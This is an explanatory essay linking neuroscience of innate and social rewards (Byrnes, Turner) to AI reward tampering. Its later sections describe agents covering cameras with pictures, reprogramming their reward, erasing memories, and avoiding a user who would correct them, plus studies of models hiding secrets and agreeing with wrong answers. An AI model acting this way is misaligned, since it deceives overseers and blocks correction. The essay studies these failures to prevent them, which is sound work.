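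To show that this burst is reward, the researchers would also have to check that it causes learning, as in the test suggested for the salt lever. They could present a new smell before the tone, without any salt, and see whether the rats began to approach the smell. If no burst appeared, Byrnes could attribute its absence to the extra step between the tone and the salt, so the experiment should also include rats that see only the light.

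## Rewards set off by thoughts about other people

The genome can connect an innate rule to the taste of salt, but not directly to the thought that a friend is proud of you, because no sensory nerve signals that. People have to learn what pride is, who the friend is and what counts as an achievement. The innate circuits can therefore respond to such a thought only through a learned link, as with debt or grades.

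Byrnes calls the difficulty of making this link the symbol-grounding problem. The link would have to be precise. If Jun tells you that Xiu thinks you are cute, you may feel very differently than if Jun tells you that Fang does, even though the cortex builds both thoughts from the same kinds of material.

### Turner's argument

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) that no innate circuit can directly detect thoughts about other people. He compares the genome to a programmer who wants to build an AI that values trees. The programmer can't write a reward function that looks up how many trees the AI believes there are, because nobody knows before training which parts of the network will come to represent trees. By the same reasoning, the genome cannot build a circuit that fires when a person thinks about death, family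 or someone of higher status.

The concept of a person may not end up in much the same place in everyone's brain. Turner says that people blind from birth develop very different functional areas in the cortex. A circuit wired to the place where sighted people have the concept would miss it in blind people, who would then lack any concern for others that depended on the circuit. Turner put the chance that evolution had found some other way at under 4 percent, later raised it to 8, and finally lowered it to 3.

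Turner accepts that the genome can build detectors for direct sensory input, such as a cute-face detector connected to cells in the eye. He concludes that human values must come from experience and fairly simple innate machinery, such as learning rules and basic rewards.

Some readers pointed to imprinting as a counterexample. A newly hatched chick follows any large thing that keeps moving nearby and soon learns to recognise it in particular. This is usually its mother, but it can also be a human or a glider. Turner answered that imprinting starts from sensory cues, so the genome never has to find a learned concept. That is true, but something the chick has learned still ends up triggering an innate response, which is all a reward circuit needs.

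Another reader argued that the cortex learns to predict signals from the body, which ties its concepts to much older control circuits. For example, just thinking of a dangerous-looking person with a weapon sets off bodily fear. Turner expected some of this, but asked for evidence that it gives the genome access to abstract concepts.

### How innate circuits could read another person's feelings

Byrnes's answer in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) combines crude detectors with the learned predictors from his general model. The process has five steps:

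1. Innate detectors in the brainstem respond to faces, voices, touch and eye contact. They switch on a signal in the innate circuits that means roughly "I am thinking of another person".
2. A learned predictor trains on this signal. Afterwards, the thought of an absent friend can switch it on too, because the innate circuits defer to the predictor.
3. The detectors also draw attention to whatever triggered them, which controls what the predictors learn. If a spider appears while someone is daydreaming about Taylor Swift, the brainstem first forces their attention onto the spider, so the fear attaches to spiders and not to the singer.
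4. The person signal turns attention away from one's own bodily feelings for a fraction of a second. The cortex's models of feelings then settle into whatever fits the other person.
5. Predictors trained on one's own feelings read these models. Because the person signal is on, the innate circuits treat the result as the other person's feeling.

Byrnes illustrates this with an employee whose boss, Zoe, is tyrannical. One predictor of the employee's stress uses what the employee sees, and learns that conversations with Zoe are stressful. Another uses the cortex's models of feelings, and learns only while the employee is attending to their own body. It learns that the concept of feeling stressed goes with actual stress. If Zoe looks stressed, that concept becomes active in the employee's cortex, and the second predictor responds even if the employee is calm.

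The second predictor has to stop learning at such moments. Otherwise its response to Zoe's stress would fade whenever the employee stayed calm, just as a fear fades when nothing bad follows.

An innate rule then turns the reading into reward. Byrnes draws it as a circuit, which we can simplify to a formula:

reward = a × f × p

Here p is how pleased the other person seems, f ranges from negative for an enemy to positive for a friend, and a is the brief rise in arousal on noticing them, which reflects how much seems to be at stake. The numbers below are only illustrations.

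| Situation | a | f | p | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friendly neighbour is pleased | 0.2 | +1 | +0.5 | +0.1 |
| A friendly boss is pleased | 0.8 | +1 | +0.5 | +0.4 |
| A close friend is in pain | 0.8 | +1 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| An enemy is in pain | 0.8 | −1 | −0.5 | +0.4 |

Byrnes suggests that f depends partly on experience, so that someone who brings food when you are hungry moves towards "friend".

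Byrnes infers from the model that social instincts can react directly only to what other people seem to feel, not to what they see or think. If Zoe is looking at a saxophone, the innate circuits cannot respond to that, because they have signals for pain, arousal and pleasure but none for saxophones.

He is very confident about the detectors and the learned predictors, fairly confident about the control of attention, and much less confident about the reward rule. The May 2026 preprint still presents the whole as a sketch, but it draws on research into visual detection, learning in the amygdala and the brainstem's control of attention. The evidence is strongest for the detectors. In *Neonatal Transitions in Social Behavior and Their Implications for Autism*, Shultz, Klin and Jones describe reflex-like responses that turn newborns towards their caregivers from birth. Within six months these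 give way to responses that depend closely on what the caregiver does.

Nobody has found the person signal or the friend-or-enemy signal. Byrnes guesses that both are in the hypothalamus and proposes looking for the person signal by tracing the outputs of an innate face detector and studying each target in turn.

### Sympathy reward

In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes calls the pleasure of a friend's happiness and the displeasure of a friend's suffering "sympathy reward". The detectors and the rule are innate, but a person has to learn who their friends are and what makes those friends suffer, such as losing a job. Bad news about a friend can therefore produce negative reward even when nobody is in sight, because the thought activates both the person predictor and the predictor of displeasure.

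Studies of rats offer some support. Byrnes cites a 2014 study in which rats freed trapped companions, but only when they felt friendly towards them, and a 2015 study in which rats chose the arm of a maze that helped another rat. He admits that his circuit isn't needed to explain either result, since rats might simply find another rat's happy squeak rewarding. The negative half of the rule would suggest that rats will work to harm a rat they hate, but he found no evidence either way.

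Some brain scans show activity in the striatum when people watch others receive rewards. Like the striatal responses to imagined events, this could be learned value. The hypothalamus does contain circuits for social behaviour. According to Byrnes, its medial preoptic area contains the main controllers of at least two positive social behaviours, including mating. He also cites a 2025 paper by Liu and colleagues for a separate circuit behind loneliness. But a brain could register a lack of company, much as it registers a lack of food, without inferring anyone's feelings.

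Sympathy reward also gives people a reason to avoid noticing suffering. They can escape the negative reward by changing any part of the formula. They can look away, or dwell on someone's deformities instead of their face, so that the person signal stays off. They can also come to see the sufferer as unimportant (a falls), as an enemy (f changes sign) or as actually doing fine (p rises). Byrnes explains dehumanisation and compassion fatigue this way.

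It is harder for him to explain why anyone keeps paying attention to a suffering friend. He suggests that anxiety holds people's attention, that they enjoy seeing themselves as compassionate, and that other drives such as love contribute. These suggestions are reasonable, but with so many factors involved, the model can explain both helping and turning away, and we can't use it to predict which will happen.

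The opposite mistake is sympathy for things that may feel nothing, such as teddy bears. Crude detectors would respond to dolls, which have faces, and to puppies, which share features with human babies. People can feel sorry for a doll even when they know it is stuffed with cotton, which is slight evidence for innate detectors. Such mistakes also show that the rule does not track welfare itself, which would matter to anyone who wanted to copy it into an AI.

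### Approval reward

Byrnes argues that a friend's pride in you can feel good without the innate circuits knowing that the friend's good feeling is about you. Someone who makes eye contact with you, or walks up and says "hey", is almost certainly thinking about you, and the person signal is strongest at these moments. The rule therefore often rewards you when someone feels good while thinking of you, and you learn to want that. *Social drives 2* (2025) calls this approval reward and traces pride, the pursuit of prestige and much of norm-following to it.

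This reward needs no innate circuitry beyond the circuit for sympathy. People learn who matters and what those people admire, such as honesty or baggy jeans. They can then get some of the reward by imagining that a friend is watching. Byrnes thinks imagined approval is much weaker than real praise, but so easy to get that people may turn to it 10,000 times a day without noticing. When someone important compliments one of his essays, he feels a strong urge to reread it, and he believes he is picturing that person enjoying each paragraph.

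This raises the same problem as the hungry person's daydream of lunch, which the innate circuits eventually correct. The social model offers a reason why imagined approval might keep producing reward. In Byrnes's simplified example of visual imagination, a predictor keeps responding but does not learn while a person imagines something. If that held for every predictor, the one for digestive enzymes could never learn to ignore an imagined lunch. Byrnes would have to specify which predictors learn during imagination.

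People also tend to follow norms even when they are sure nobody will find out. Byrnes compares this to sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside. You know the spider cannot get out, but you still feel uneasy. He expects the effect to be small and sometimes too weak to stop people from breaking a norm.

A reader objected that approval cannot explain why people began punishing those who break norms, because punishing a liar shows others that you value honesty only if they already know that people punish what they dislike. Byrnes replied with a two-stage story. In the first stage, two sisters quarrel over whether to get pizza or sushi, and each becomes a little more of an enemy to the other. In the second, everyone has learned that anger signals disapproval, so a person can show anger at a liar to impress someone who values honesty. The reader found this plausible if Byrnes can explain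 how people move between friend and enemy.

Even if one circuit produces both sympathy and approval reward, Byrnes says, a person can be strong in one and weak in the other, depending on when the circuit fires. Someone who barely reacts to a voice in the distance but reacts strongly to eye contact will mostly learn to want approval. He suggests the reverse for many autistic people, who may react strongly to distant people but avoid eye contact because it is overwhelming. He also predicts that thrill-seekers care more about status relative to compassion, but has not checked this.

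Byrnes used to think that we crave approval from people in proportion to how much we admire them. He now thinks it depends on how much seems at stake when we deal with them. His nine-year-old son longs to impress his parents but hardly cared about a four-year-old who idolised him. This example fits both explanations equally well, since the boy presumably also admires his parents more than he admired the younger child.

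### Laughing alone

Byrnes has a simpler rule for laughter, which doesn't require reading anyone else's feelings. In *A Theory of Laughter*, first published in 2023, he proposes that an innate circuit triggers laughter when it receives some evidence of danger or high stakes together with stronger evidence of safety. The circuit also makes the person feel safer and more energetic. The rule suits play, in which young animals practise for real fights and laughter signals to the other animal that the fight isn't real. It also explains why tickling can stop being fun, since overly strong signs of danger cancel the feeling of safety.

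Experience determines which thoughts count as dangerous or safe. For humans, the danger may be embarrassment, a broken taboo or a threat to status. Byrnes doubts that one thought can supply both the danger signal and the safety signal, but two thoughts in quick succession can, because thoughts can change several times a second while arousal takes a second or two to fade. In a well-known joke, a hunter phones to say his friend has collapsed and may be dead. The operator tells him to make sure the friend is dead, and he fires a shot. The listener switches between two meanings of "make sure", one alarming and one ordinary for hunters, and the two signals overlap. Someone who remembers the joke alone in bed can supply both signals from memory.

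Byrnes originally required a third condition, evidence that other people are present, because Robert Provine had found that people laugh about 30 times as much in company as alone. He dropped it in December 2024, after an autistic reader said it did not match their experience. By then, his own theory also implied that autistic people would often lack the necessary signal. He now thinks people laugh more in company because they encounter more things to laugh at and deliberately turn small chuckles into loud laughs. Both are likely, but he has no measurement showing that together they account for the factor of 30.

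Rats make ultrasonic chirps when they play, and many researchers regard these as a form of laughter. Rats without a cortex play much like other rats, which is evidence for an innate rule outside the learning areas. In 2023, Gloveli and colleagues found a part of the periaqueductal grey involved in rat laughter. Researchers have also set off the chirps by stimulating the medial preoptic area. But nobody has found cells that weigh danger against safety.

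A reader of *A theory of laughter* proposed instead that jokes work through the tension between two interpretations. When inventing jokes, this reader looks for that tension without considering danger or safety. *The evolution and functions of laughter and humor* proposes that laughter spread playful feelings through small groups of early hominids during brief periods of safety and plenty. Like Byrnes's theory, this account links laughter to safety, but it makes the social effect central, so solitary laughter would be a by-product.

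Laughter is also a bodily reaction, like the release of insulin before a meal, so a thought that triggers laughter is not necessarily rewarding. The evidence for reward is the pleasant feeling that comes with the laughter.

### Doubts about the shared machinery

One critic of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* doubted that attention is selective enough. If a spider lands on an exercise bike in a dark basement, the bike is at the centre of attention too, but few people would become afraid of exercise bikes. Byrnes accepted that the predictor would learn to treat the bike, the basement and the lighting as weak evidence of danger, but harmless encounters with other bikes would soon weaken the bike's association with danger further. For social feelings, this means that the predictor should learn little from a single encounter and need many to give reliable readings.

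Another reader suggested that believing a friend is happy and trying to convince yourself that she is might activate much the same neurons. If so, people could keep rewarding themselves with false beliefs about their friends. Byrnes replied that people cannot choose what to believe, because their thoughts have to fit what they know and perceive. He said that part of his reasoning depends on details of brain algorithms that he does not want to discuss publicly, so others cannot fully assess his answer.

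The same reader suggested that innate circuits might read emotions directly from facial expressions and tone of voice, which would be simpler than relying on one's own feelings. Byrnes objects that blind people seem to have normal social intuitions. This counts against a system that uses only faces, but not against one that also uses voices.

Learned concepts may also drift over a lifetime, leaving a predictor connected to neurons whose meaning has changed. Byrnes points out that adults can recall and understand memories from decades earlier, so the neurons that represent a concept probably stay fairly stable after early childhood. In his model, the predictors are also corrected regularly, one by real faces and voices and the other by the person's own feelings. A system that stops learning after a short window, as in imprinting, could not be corrected this way.

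### Culture and ordinary rewards

Social values might need no special circuit. Parents smile and give praise while they feed and comfort a child, so approval could become a secondary reward, and the child could learn other social values from their culture. This is close to Turner's conclusion, which he and Quintin Pope developed into "shard theory". *The heritability of human values* criticises their theory using evidence from behaviour genetics.

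Byrnes also cites heritability when he attributes many personality differences to the strength of innate drives. Heritability is weak evidence for any particular drive, because genes that affect general arousal or learning speed could also make one person care more about approval than another, even if approval were a secondary reward.

Both sides agree that the innate part of what people want is small compared with the learned part. A comment on *The heritability of human values* estimates that describing innate reward would take thousands of lines of code, while describing an adult's desires would take millions or billions. The two sides disagree about whether innate reward includes a rule about other people's feelings.

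Some philosophers and psychologists propose more innate structure than Byrnes does. Westra and Andrews, in *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms*, list explanations of norm-following that range from reinforcement learning to adaptations specific to norms. *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes a dedicated system that learns local rules and motivates people to follow them and to punish offenders. Proponents of such a system face Turner's problem directly, since they have to explain how the genome could recognise a learned rule.

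Secondary rewards should fade when no other reward follows them, but approval keeps bringing help, friends and opportunities, so people rarely find out in everyday life whether it would stop being rewarding without them. Byrnes doubts that psychology experiments would help, because he could easily explain any result. A reader who gave him several counterexamples, including envy of friends and compassion for enemies, remarked that he seemed to be adding parts to the model as he went.

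An experiment modelled on the salt lever could test the rule more strictly. Rats would learn that one sound means a treat for a cage-mate and another means a mild shock for it. If they came to prefer the first sound, researchers would make each rat and its cage-mate rivals in a different place, without playing the sounds. Under Byrnes's rule, f would change sign, and the rats should prefer the second sound when they next heard both. As with the salt lever, this switch would rule out the possibility that the rats were relying on a stored value, but not that they were evaluating the consequences afresh. If the preference did not change, the rule could still hold in humans, because rats might lack spite.

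## Rewarding predictions or observations when sensors are tampered with

Someone who looks away from a suffering friend may feel better without helping the friend. An artificial agent could similarly increase its reward by putting a picture in front of the camera that determines it. AI researchers call this tampering, and often use "wireheading" for the extreme case, in which an agent takes direct control of its reward. The name goes back to a 1954 experiment by James Olds and Peter Milner, in which rats neglected food to stimulate their own brains through a wire.

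### The delusion box

In 2011, Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied tampering with an imaginary device called the delusion box. Everything the agent senses passes through the box, and the agent can program the box to change it. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes the effect on reward with the formula

r = d(ř)

where ř is the reward before any interference, d is the change the agent has made, and r is the reward it observes. If d always returns 1, the agent observes full reward whatever happens outside.

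Ring and Orseau considered four idealised agents with different aims:

| Agent | What it tries to maximise | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | Reward, which is part of its input | Sets the reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal early, judged by its inputs | Gives itself the shortest series of inputs that counts as success |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next input | Gives itself inputs that are easy to predict |
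| Knowledge-seeking | Learning about its environment | Does not use it consistently |

Suppose the first agent expects an average reward of 0.5 without the box, and P is its confidence that the box exists. Using the box is worth at least P, while not using it is worth at most 0.5P + (1 − P), because the reward might be perfect if there is no box. At P = 0.8, these bounds are 0.8 and 0.6. The agent will therefore use the box once P exceeds two-thirds, if not sooner. The knowledge-seeking agent has no such motive, because it can learn little about the outside world from a box that follows its own program.

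Ring and Orseau compare the first agent to a drug user, except that it can still reason and take in information. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their view of the world, which Ring and Orseau find closer to the human case. The two researchers offer these results as arguments rather than full proofs.

The arguments also assume an agent that predicts its future reward and plans to maximize it. Turner thinks this misdescribes reinforcement learning. In his view, reward strengthens whatever thinking led to it, and need not become the agent's goal. Byrnes imagines an agent that gets a reward whenever someone presses a red button on the wall. The agent would probably come to want people to press the button, and might seize control of it, but it wouldn't necessarily want to open the wall and short-circuit the wire behind the button. But if it ever did short-circuit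 the wire, the reward would reinforce doing so.

Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, replies that the rewards do not discourage an agent from aiming at the reward signal itself, because an accurate model of where rewards come from predicts them at least as well as any other model. Turner answers that the order of learning could matter. An agent that first comes to value diamonds, and only later learns how its reward works, might never start aiming at the signal. Demski doubts that order matters this much in neural networks, though his confidence is low.

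### Two ways to score a plan

The usual proposal for preventing tampering is to have the agent judge each plan by what it predicts will happen in the world, using the standards it has now. We can compare this with an agent that judges plans by its sensors:

- observation-based score = Σ P(o | plan) × R(o), summed over possible sensor readings o
- prediction-based score = Σ P(s | plan) × U(s), summed over possible states of the world s

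P is the probability the agent's current model assigns to each reading or state. R and U are the agent's current standards for scoring them. The agent scores a plan with several steps by adding up the scores of the steps.

Suppose the agent has to protect a diamond, and a camera is pointed at it. Both R and U are 1 for a diamond and 0 for no diamond. If the agent stands guard, the diamond will still be there with probability 0.9, and the camera will correctly show whether it is there. If the agent covers the camera with a picture of the diamond and leaves, a thief will certainly take the diamond, but the camera will certainly show a diamond.

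The observation-based score is 0.9 for guarding the diamond and 1.0 for putting the picture over the camera, so the agent covers the camera. The prediction-based score is 0.9 for guarding and 0 for the picture, so the agent stands guard. Both agents use the same model, which predicts that the picture will not save the diamond. The first agent covers the camera anyway because its score does not count the loss of the diamond.

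The proposal's two parts prevent different kinds of tampering, as a third plan shows. The agent could leave the camera alone, reprogram its reward to always read 1, and let the thief in.

| Plan | Reward signal the agent will receive | Present standard applied to the camera | Present standard applied to the predicted world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard the diamond | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Cover the camera with a picture | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
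| Reprogram the reward | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, argues that agents built to maximise expected reward will often work against human goals, and proposes agents that learn which outcomes to value instead. In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, Demski describes agents that assess future plans with their current utility function rather than predicting what it will output later. This removes the motive to reprogram the reward, because the agent judges that plan by the function it has now. But such an agent will still cover the camera if its utility function takes only sensor readings as input.

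To remove that motive as well, the standard has to apply to the agent's model of the world. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, took this idea from his own thinking. He could not see or hear his dogs, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen, and he cared about their happiness. His judgement rested on a mental model, and he wanted to keep that model accurate.

Hibbard tested the idea on a small artificial world with three hidden variables that follow a repeating pattern. The agent can see two of them and scores a point whenever it correctly guesses the third. It can also replace its view with inputs it chooses. At each step there is a 1 percent chance that the pattern breaks, so an agent that replaces its view will gradually lose track of the variables and end up guessing at random. Hibbard proved that, once the agent has learned how this world works, it will not replace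 its view.

The proof covers one example, and it depends on the agent needing new information. Hibbard notes that if the pattern never broke, an agent that had learned it would have no reason to keep observing. The delusion box would neither help nor harm such an agent.

### Changing the standard or the predictor

An agent that judges plans by its current standards may also have an incentive to keep those standards, even when they are wrong. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a grid world containing rocks and diamonds. The user wants diamonds, but the reward program mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent moves past the user, the user corrects the program. The agent can also change the program.

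A standard reinforcement learner changes its reward program to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both. A second agent judges outcomes by its current standard and foresees that a correction would change its later behaviour, so it avoids the user and collects rocks. A third agent also judges by its current standard, but plans as if that standard will guide all its future actions. It therefore has no reason to avoid the user, and it collects diamonds after being corrected. The third agent is the easiest to correct, but it will not protect its reward program from accidental damage.

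An agent can also tamper with its own model of the world. Suppose the agent guarding the diamond could cover the camera and then erase its memory of doing so. Later it would see the picture and be 99 percent sure that the diamond was safe. This plan scores 0.99 and beats standing guard if the agent ranks plans by what it will believe later, but it scores 0 if the agent ranks them by what it predicts now.

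The same applies to the hungry person who tries to believe there is food in the cupboard. If they succeeded, the innate circuits Byrnes describes would reward them, at least until an override. But they have to choose the plan while they still know the cupboard is empty. The protection against tampering with beliefs comes from judging the plan before those beliefs change, not from making the reward depend on them.

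Ordinary learning can cause a similar problem even when the system isn't trying to cheat. Everitt and colleagues imagine a model that represents 90 percent confidence in one state of the world as (0.9, 0.1). After more training, the model might represent the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that still uses the first number would then reward the opposite state. Drifting concepts would cause the same problem in Byrnes's model, which is one reason his predictors need regular corrections.

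### A predictor trained on camera readings

The prediction-based score works only if the state s in the formula includes the diamond itself. The agent learns its model from observations, so the model may represent "the camera shows a diamond" instead.

Suppose a predictor trains on 1,000 recordings, with the camera's output treated as the right answer each time. In 990 of them the camera is accurate, and in the other 10 someone has put a picture in front of it. A predictor that tracks the diamond makes 10 apparent errors, while one that tracks the camera makes none, so training favours the wrong predictor. If nobody had ever fooled the camera, neither predictor would make errors, and the training data could not be used to tell them apart. A reward built on the camera-tracking predictor would again give covering the camera a score of 1.0, even though the reward is formally based on predictions.

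Everitt and colleagues describe when this can be avoided. In another version of their grid world, the agent can stick small pictures of diamonds on its camera lens. The pictures move with the agent, and it can later clear the lens. Keeping track of the real diamonds helps a model predict the agent's observations, because some of them are accurate and others reveal the pictures. It would not help if no possible observation could reveal the difference between the pictures and real diamonds.

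Even if the model represents the diamond correctly, the reward still has to pick out the right part of the model. Hibbard's method gives the agent a description, such as a person's name and appearance, and has it find a match in what it has learned. Turner and Byrnes raise the same problem about the genome, but a programmer, unlike the genome, can supply photographs and text.

Demski considers having people label examples instead. To teach an agent to build bridges, they would label situations in its model as "bridge" or "no bridge". They could label a situation where a video of a bridge is playing in front of the camera as "no bridge". But the agent might learn that "bridge" means "a situation that people labelled as a bridge during training", which fits the labels at least as well as the intended meaning does. More labels cannot correct this, since every new label also fits the unintended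 meaning. Demski suggests that people could also judge the agent's hypotheses, for example by classifying bridges in imaginary worlds where nobody is labelling anything. People would then need a way to understand the hypotheses.

The overrides from the brain's innate circuits also depend on observations. Skin sensors detect warmth, the tongue detects salt, and a visual detector in the brainstem responds to things that look like spiders. None of them directly detects whether a sweater is warm, whether the body will gain sodium, or whether a spider is dangerous. A learned predictor can respond to an unseen spider, but its corrections come from these sensors. Byrnes's circuit can therefore respond to predictions, but it learns partly from observations.

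This need not make people want only sensations. The predictors take thoughts as input, and the cortex learns its model from far more information than the innate detectors provide. The concept of a friend includes what the friend does when nobody is watching, so a predictor that responds to this concept can respond to that unseen behavior too. But the corrections alone do not guarantee that the predictor will learn to respond to the concept of the friend rather than to the friend's face or voice.

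### The pointers problem

John Wentworth describes the more general difficulty in *The Pointers Problem*. People want others to be happy, not just to look happy, and they care about strangers they will never meet. Their values therefore depend on things they infer rather than sense, which statisticians call latent variables. These variables belong to a person's model of the world and may not correspond to anything outside it. Someone could care about the happiness of ghosts, for example. Wentworth asks how we could find out which real things, if any, such a variable refers to.

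An AI that learned from people's judgements could fail to distinguish preventing harm from hiding it. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks which they prefer. They rank a world low if the pictures include news reports of mass graves, but they don't notice killings that the pictures leave out. The AI may then learn to keep killings out of the news. Asking people to judge the AI's actions directly would help only if they could foresee the consequences.

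In the diamond example, U(s) looks simple because we have already said what s means. For a person's values, s would have to come from that person's model of the world, which may be wrong. If the AI uses that model, it may predict badly, but if it uses its own, the things the person cares about may have no clear counterpart in it. In a comment on the essay, Demski suggests that there may be no single correct translation between the two models. People regularly revise their picture of the world and decide what to do about things that turn out not to exist, and he thinks an AI should learn how they would want such cases handled.

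### Finding out what a model knows

If a model does keep track of the diamond, people might be able to extract that information. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes this problem for a model that predicts what cameras will show. A planner that searches for plans whose predicted video looks good may choose one that tampers with the cameras. The model might contain information about the tampering, but its predicted video will still look fine.

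One idea is to train a second component, called a reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" The reporter could become a direct translator, which gives the answer according to the model, or a human simulator, which gives the answer that a person watching the video would give. Both are right in every training case that people can judge correctly. They differ in the case that matters most, when the diamond is gone but the video looks normal.

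The Alignment Research Center, which did this work, offered prizes for solutions. Its *ELK prize results* describes a group of proposals that compare two situations with identical video, one in which the diamond is safe and one in which someone has stolen it and hacked the camera. A human simulator must give the same answer in both, so these proposals reward reporters whose answers change with what is actually happening. A later approach, described in the center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, tries to identify cases where the model predicts an intact diamond only because it predicts tampering.

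Experiments with language models have made some progress on the easier parts of the problem. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside a model to report the model's knowledge. It cites earlier work in which simple measurements of a model's internal activity recovered correct answers even when the model's output was wrong. *MechELK* (2026) uses a model's internal activity to find hidden knowledge and check that it is genuine. It succeeded in 78.3 percent of cases in which the model's answer was wrong or evasive. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained models to use a secret while denying knowledge of it. Many of their techniques helped an auditor guess the secret.

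In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tried to train a model well despite poor feedback. The model judged whether a user's answer to a simple sum was correct, and was often rewarded for agreeing with wrong answers. During training, it saw a label showing how easily the evaluator could be swayed. The researchers then tested it with a label it had never seen in training, for an evaluator who could not be swayed. It accepted 22 percent of wrong answers, compared with 48 percent for a model trained without labels. The method failed in three of nine training runs.

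In these experiments, the researchers knew the correct answers, so they could count the successes. They have not shown that the methods work when nobody can check the answer, such as when someone has tampered with a camera undetectably. A method could also do well on sums or known secrets by finding what a well-informed person would say, which is close to what a human simulator does.

### Sweetener and the gut

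Animals have some protection against misleading sensors, because several sensors can respond to the same thing at different times. In a 2020 study from Charles Zuker's laboratory, Hwei-Ee Tan and colleagues let mice choose between water containing sugar and water containing an artificial sweetener. The mice drank both at first, but within two days they drank almost only the sugar water. Sensors in the gut detect sugar and signal to the brain through the vagus nerve. When the researchers blocked this pathway, the mice did not develop the preference. Mice that could not taste sweetness still learned to prefer sugar.

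The gut's signal therefore corrects the tongue's, much as an override corrects a forecast in Byrnes's model. This also fits Dayan's idea that taste gives an early estimate of a food's value. But the gut's signal is a sensor reading too, and it can also be wrong. In 2013, Anthony Sclafani's group found that mice also came to prefer flavours paired with a substance that activates the gut's glucose sensor but provides no energy. Similarly, lithium chloride tastes like salt to a sodium-depleted rat but provides no sodium.

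These results are evidence for observation-based reward with more than one sensor. They can be explained without assuming that the mouse has any belief about nutrition. They also suggest a practical limit on tampering, since an agent would have to fool every sensor that could later correct the first one's reading.

### Refusing a drug that would feel good

Many people refuse addictive drugs even though they expect the drugs to feel good. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard explains that he refuses to take methamphetamine because he judges the life of an addict by what he cares about now, such as his health and relationships, and not by what he would care about as an addict. The same reasoning keeps the diamond guard from reprogramming its reward.

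In Byrnes's terms, the plan to take the drug has a negative learned value. Taking the drug would raise that value and make the next dose more appealing, but understanding how the drug works would not.

Refusing the drug supports the view that people judge plans by present standards, but it is little evidence of what triggers innate reward. A person who cared only about future pleasure might also refuse, because addiction can bring years of misery. The drug's effect on people who take it is more informative, because it can produce reward without any belief that something good has happened in the world, as the wire did in Olds and Milner's rats. Even if the brain normally computes some rewards from beliefs, a drug can bypass those beliefs by acting on a later stage.

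### The experience machine

A better test of what people care about would offer lifelong pleasure without the harm. In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick proposed one with an imaginary machine that could give people any experiences they wanted, such as writing a great novel or making friends, while they floated in a tank and believed it was all real. Nozick thought most people would refuse because they want to do things, not just have the experience of doing them. In a survey that Dan Weijers published in 2014, 84 percent of participants refused.

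An agent that scored plans by its future sensor readings should accept, while one that scored them by its present model of the world could refuse because it would see that there would be no novel and no friends. The survey therefore seems to support the second kind of scoring, although people might also refuse because they distrust the machine or prefer the life they know.

Felipe De Brigard reversed the question in 2010. He asked students to imagine learning that they had been in such a machine all along and could now leave. Their answers depended on what he told them about life outside:

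| Life outside the machine | Share who would stay |
|---|---|
| In a maximum-security prison | 87% |
| As a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |
| No details | 46% |

If people cared above all about living in the real world, most should choose to leave the machine whatever their real life was like. About half chose to stay even when offered a comfortable real life, which suggests that attachment to a familiar life partly explains why people refuse to enter the machine in Nozick's version. Attachment isn't the full explanation, because about half would leave for a life they knew nothing about. The groups were small, and people may not know what they would actually do.

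Someone who stays in the machine might still care about more than sensations. They may want to be with their family, and the only family they have known is there. Their choice then depends on whether "my family" refers to those simulated people or to nobody at all, which is Wentworth's pointers problem. De Brigard's results therefore don't show that people judge plans by their future experiences.

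Both surveys concern choices, and learned values could produce those choices without any innate reward for real friendship or achievement, since people learn early that fakes often disappoint. To learn more about reward, we need cases where sensory input is the same but beliefs differ. For instance, a compliment may stop being pleasant as soon as the listener learns it was sarcastic. This fits either a reward based on beliefs or a learned value that responds to them.

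Films seem to work the other way. Hibbard points out that a film does not change his model of the real world because he knows it is make-believe. Yet people cry over the deaths of characters they know are fictional. Everitt and colleagues count virtual reality as a real example of tampering, since people build the devices partly to make their own reward systems respond as if something more interesting were happening. If some of these reactions involve innate reward, knowing the truth does not always cancel that reward.

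## AI agents rewarded by their own predictions

The delusion box and the diamond guard are imaginary, but engineers have trained real agents on rewards computed from the agents' own predictions. The earliest of these rewards was meant to make an agent curious.

### Curiosity and the noisy television

In 1991, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent for its own prediction errors. The agent learns a model that predicts its next observation, and in a simple version the reward is the squared mistake:

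r = (observation − prediction)²

The agent should then seek out whatever its model cannot yet predict, and move on as the model improves. Agents in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) had no other reward, yet they learned to play many Atari games, and one got through more than 11 levels of a Mario game. The study suggests that this works partly because designers make games that keep showing new things to players who make progress.

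*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes a flaw that soon emerged in the idea. An agent can never learn to predict the images on a television that shows them at random. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) explains that the agent's prediction error stays high for as long as it watches, which gives it a reason to watch forever. The 2018 study tested this by putting a television in a maze and letting the agent change the channel. Learning slowed drastically, although with enough training some agents still learned to reach the goal reliably.

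Suppose a new room produces errors of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on over successive visits, while the television always produces an error of 1. The room can never give a total reward of more than 2, and the television gives that much after two looks. Schmidhuber's remedy was to reward the fall in error instead. The room then gives 0.5, 0.25 and so on, and the television gives nothing. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) develops a version of this remedy. *BAMDP Shaping* suggests another remedy, which is to reward the change in error from one moment to the next. The agent gains reward when it turns to the television and loses the same amount when it looks away, much like the hungry person whose daydream of food ends.

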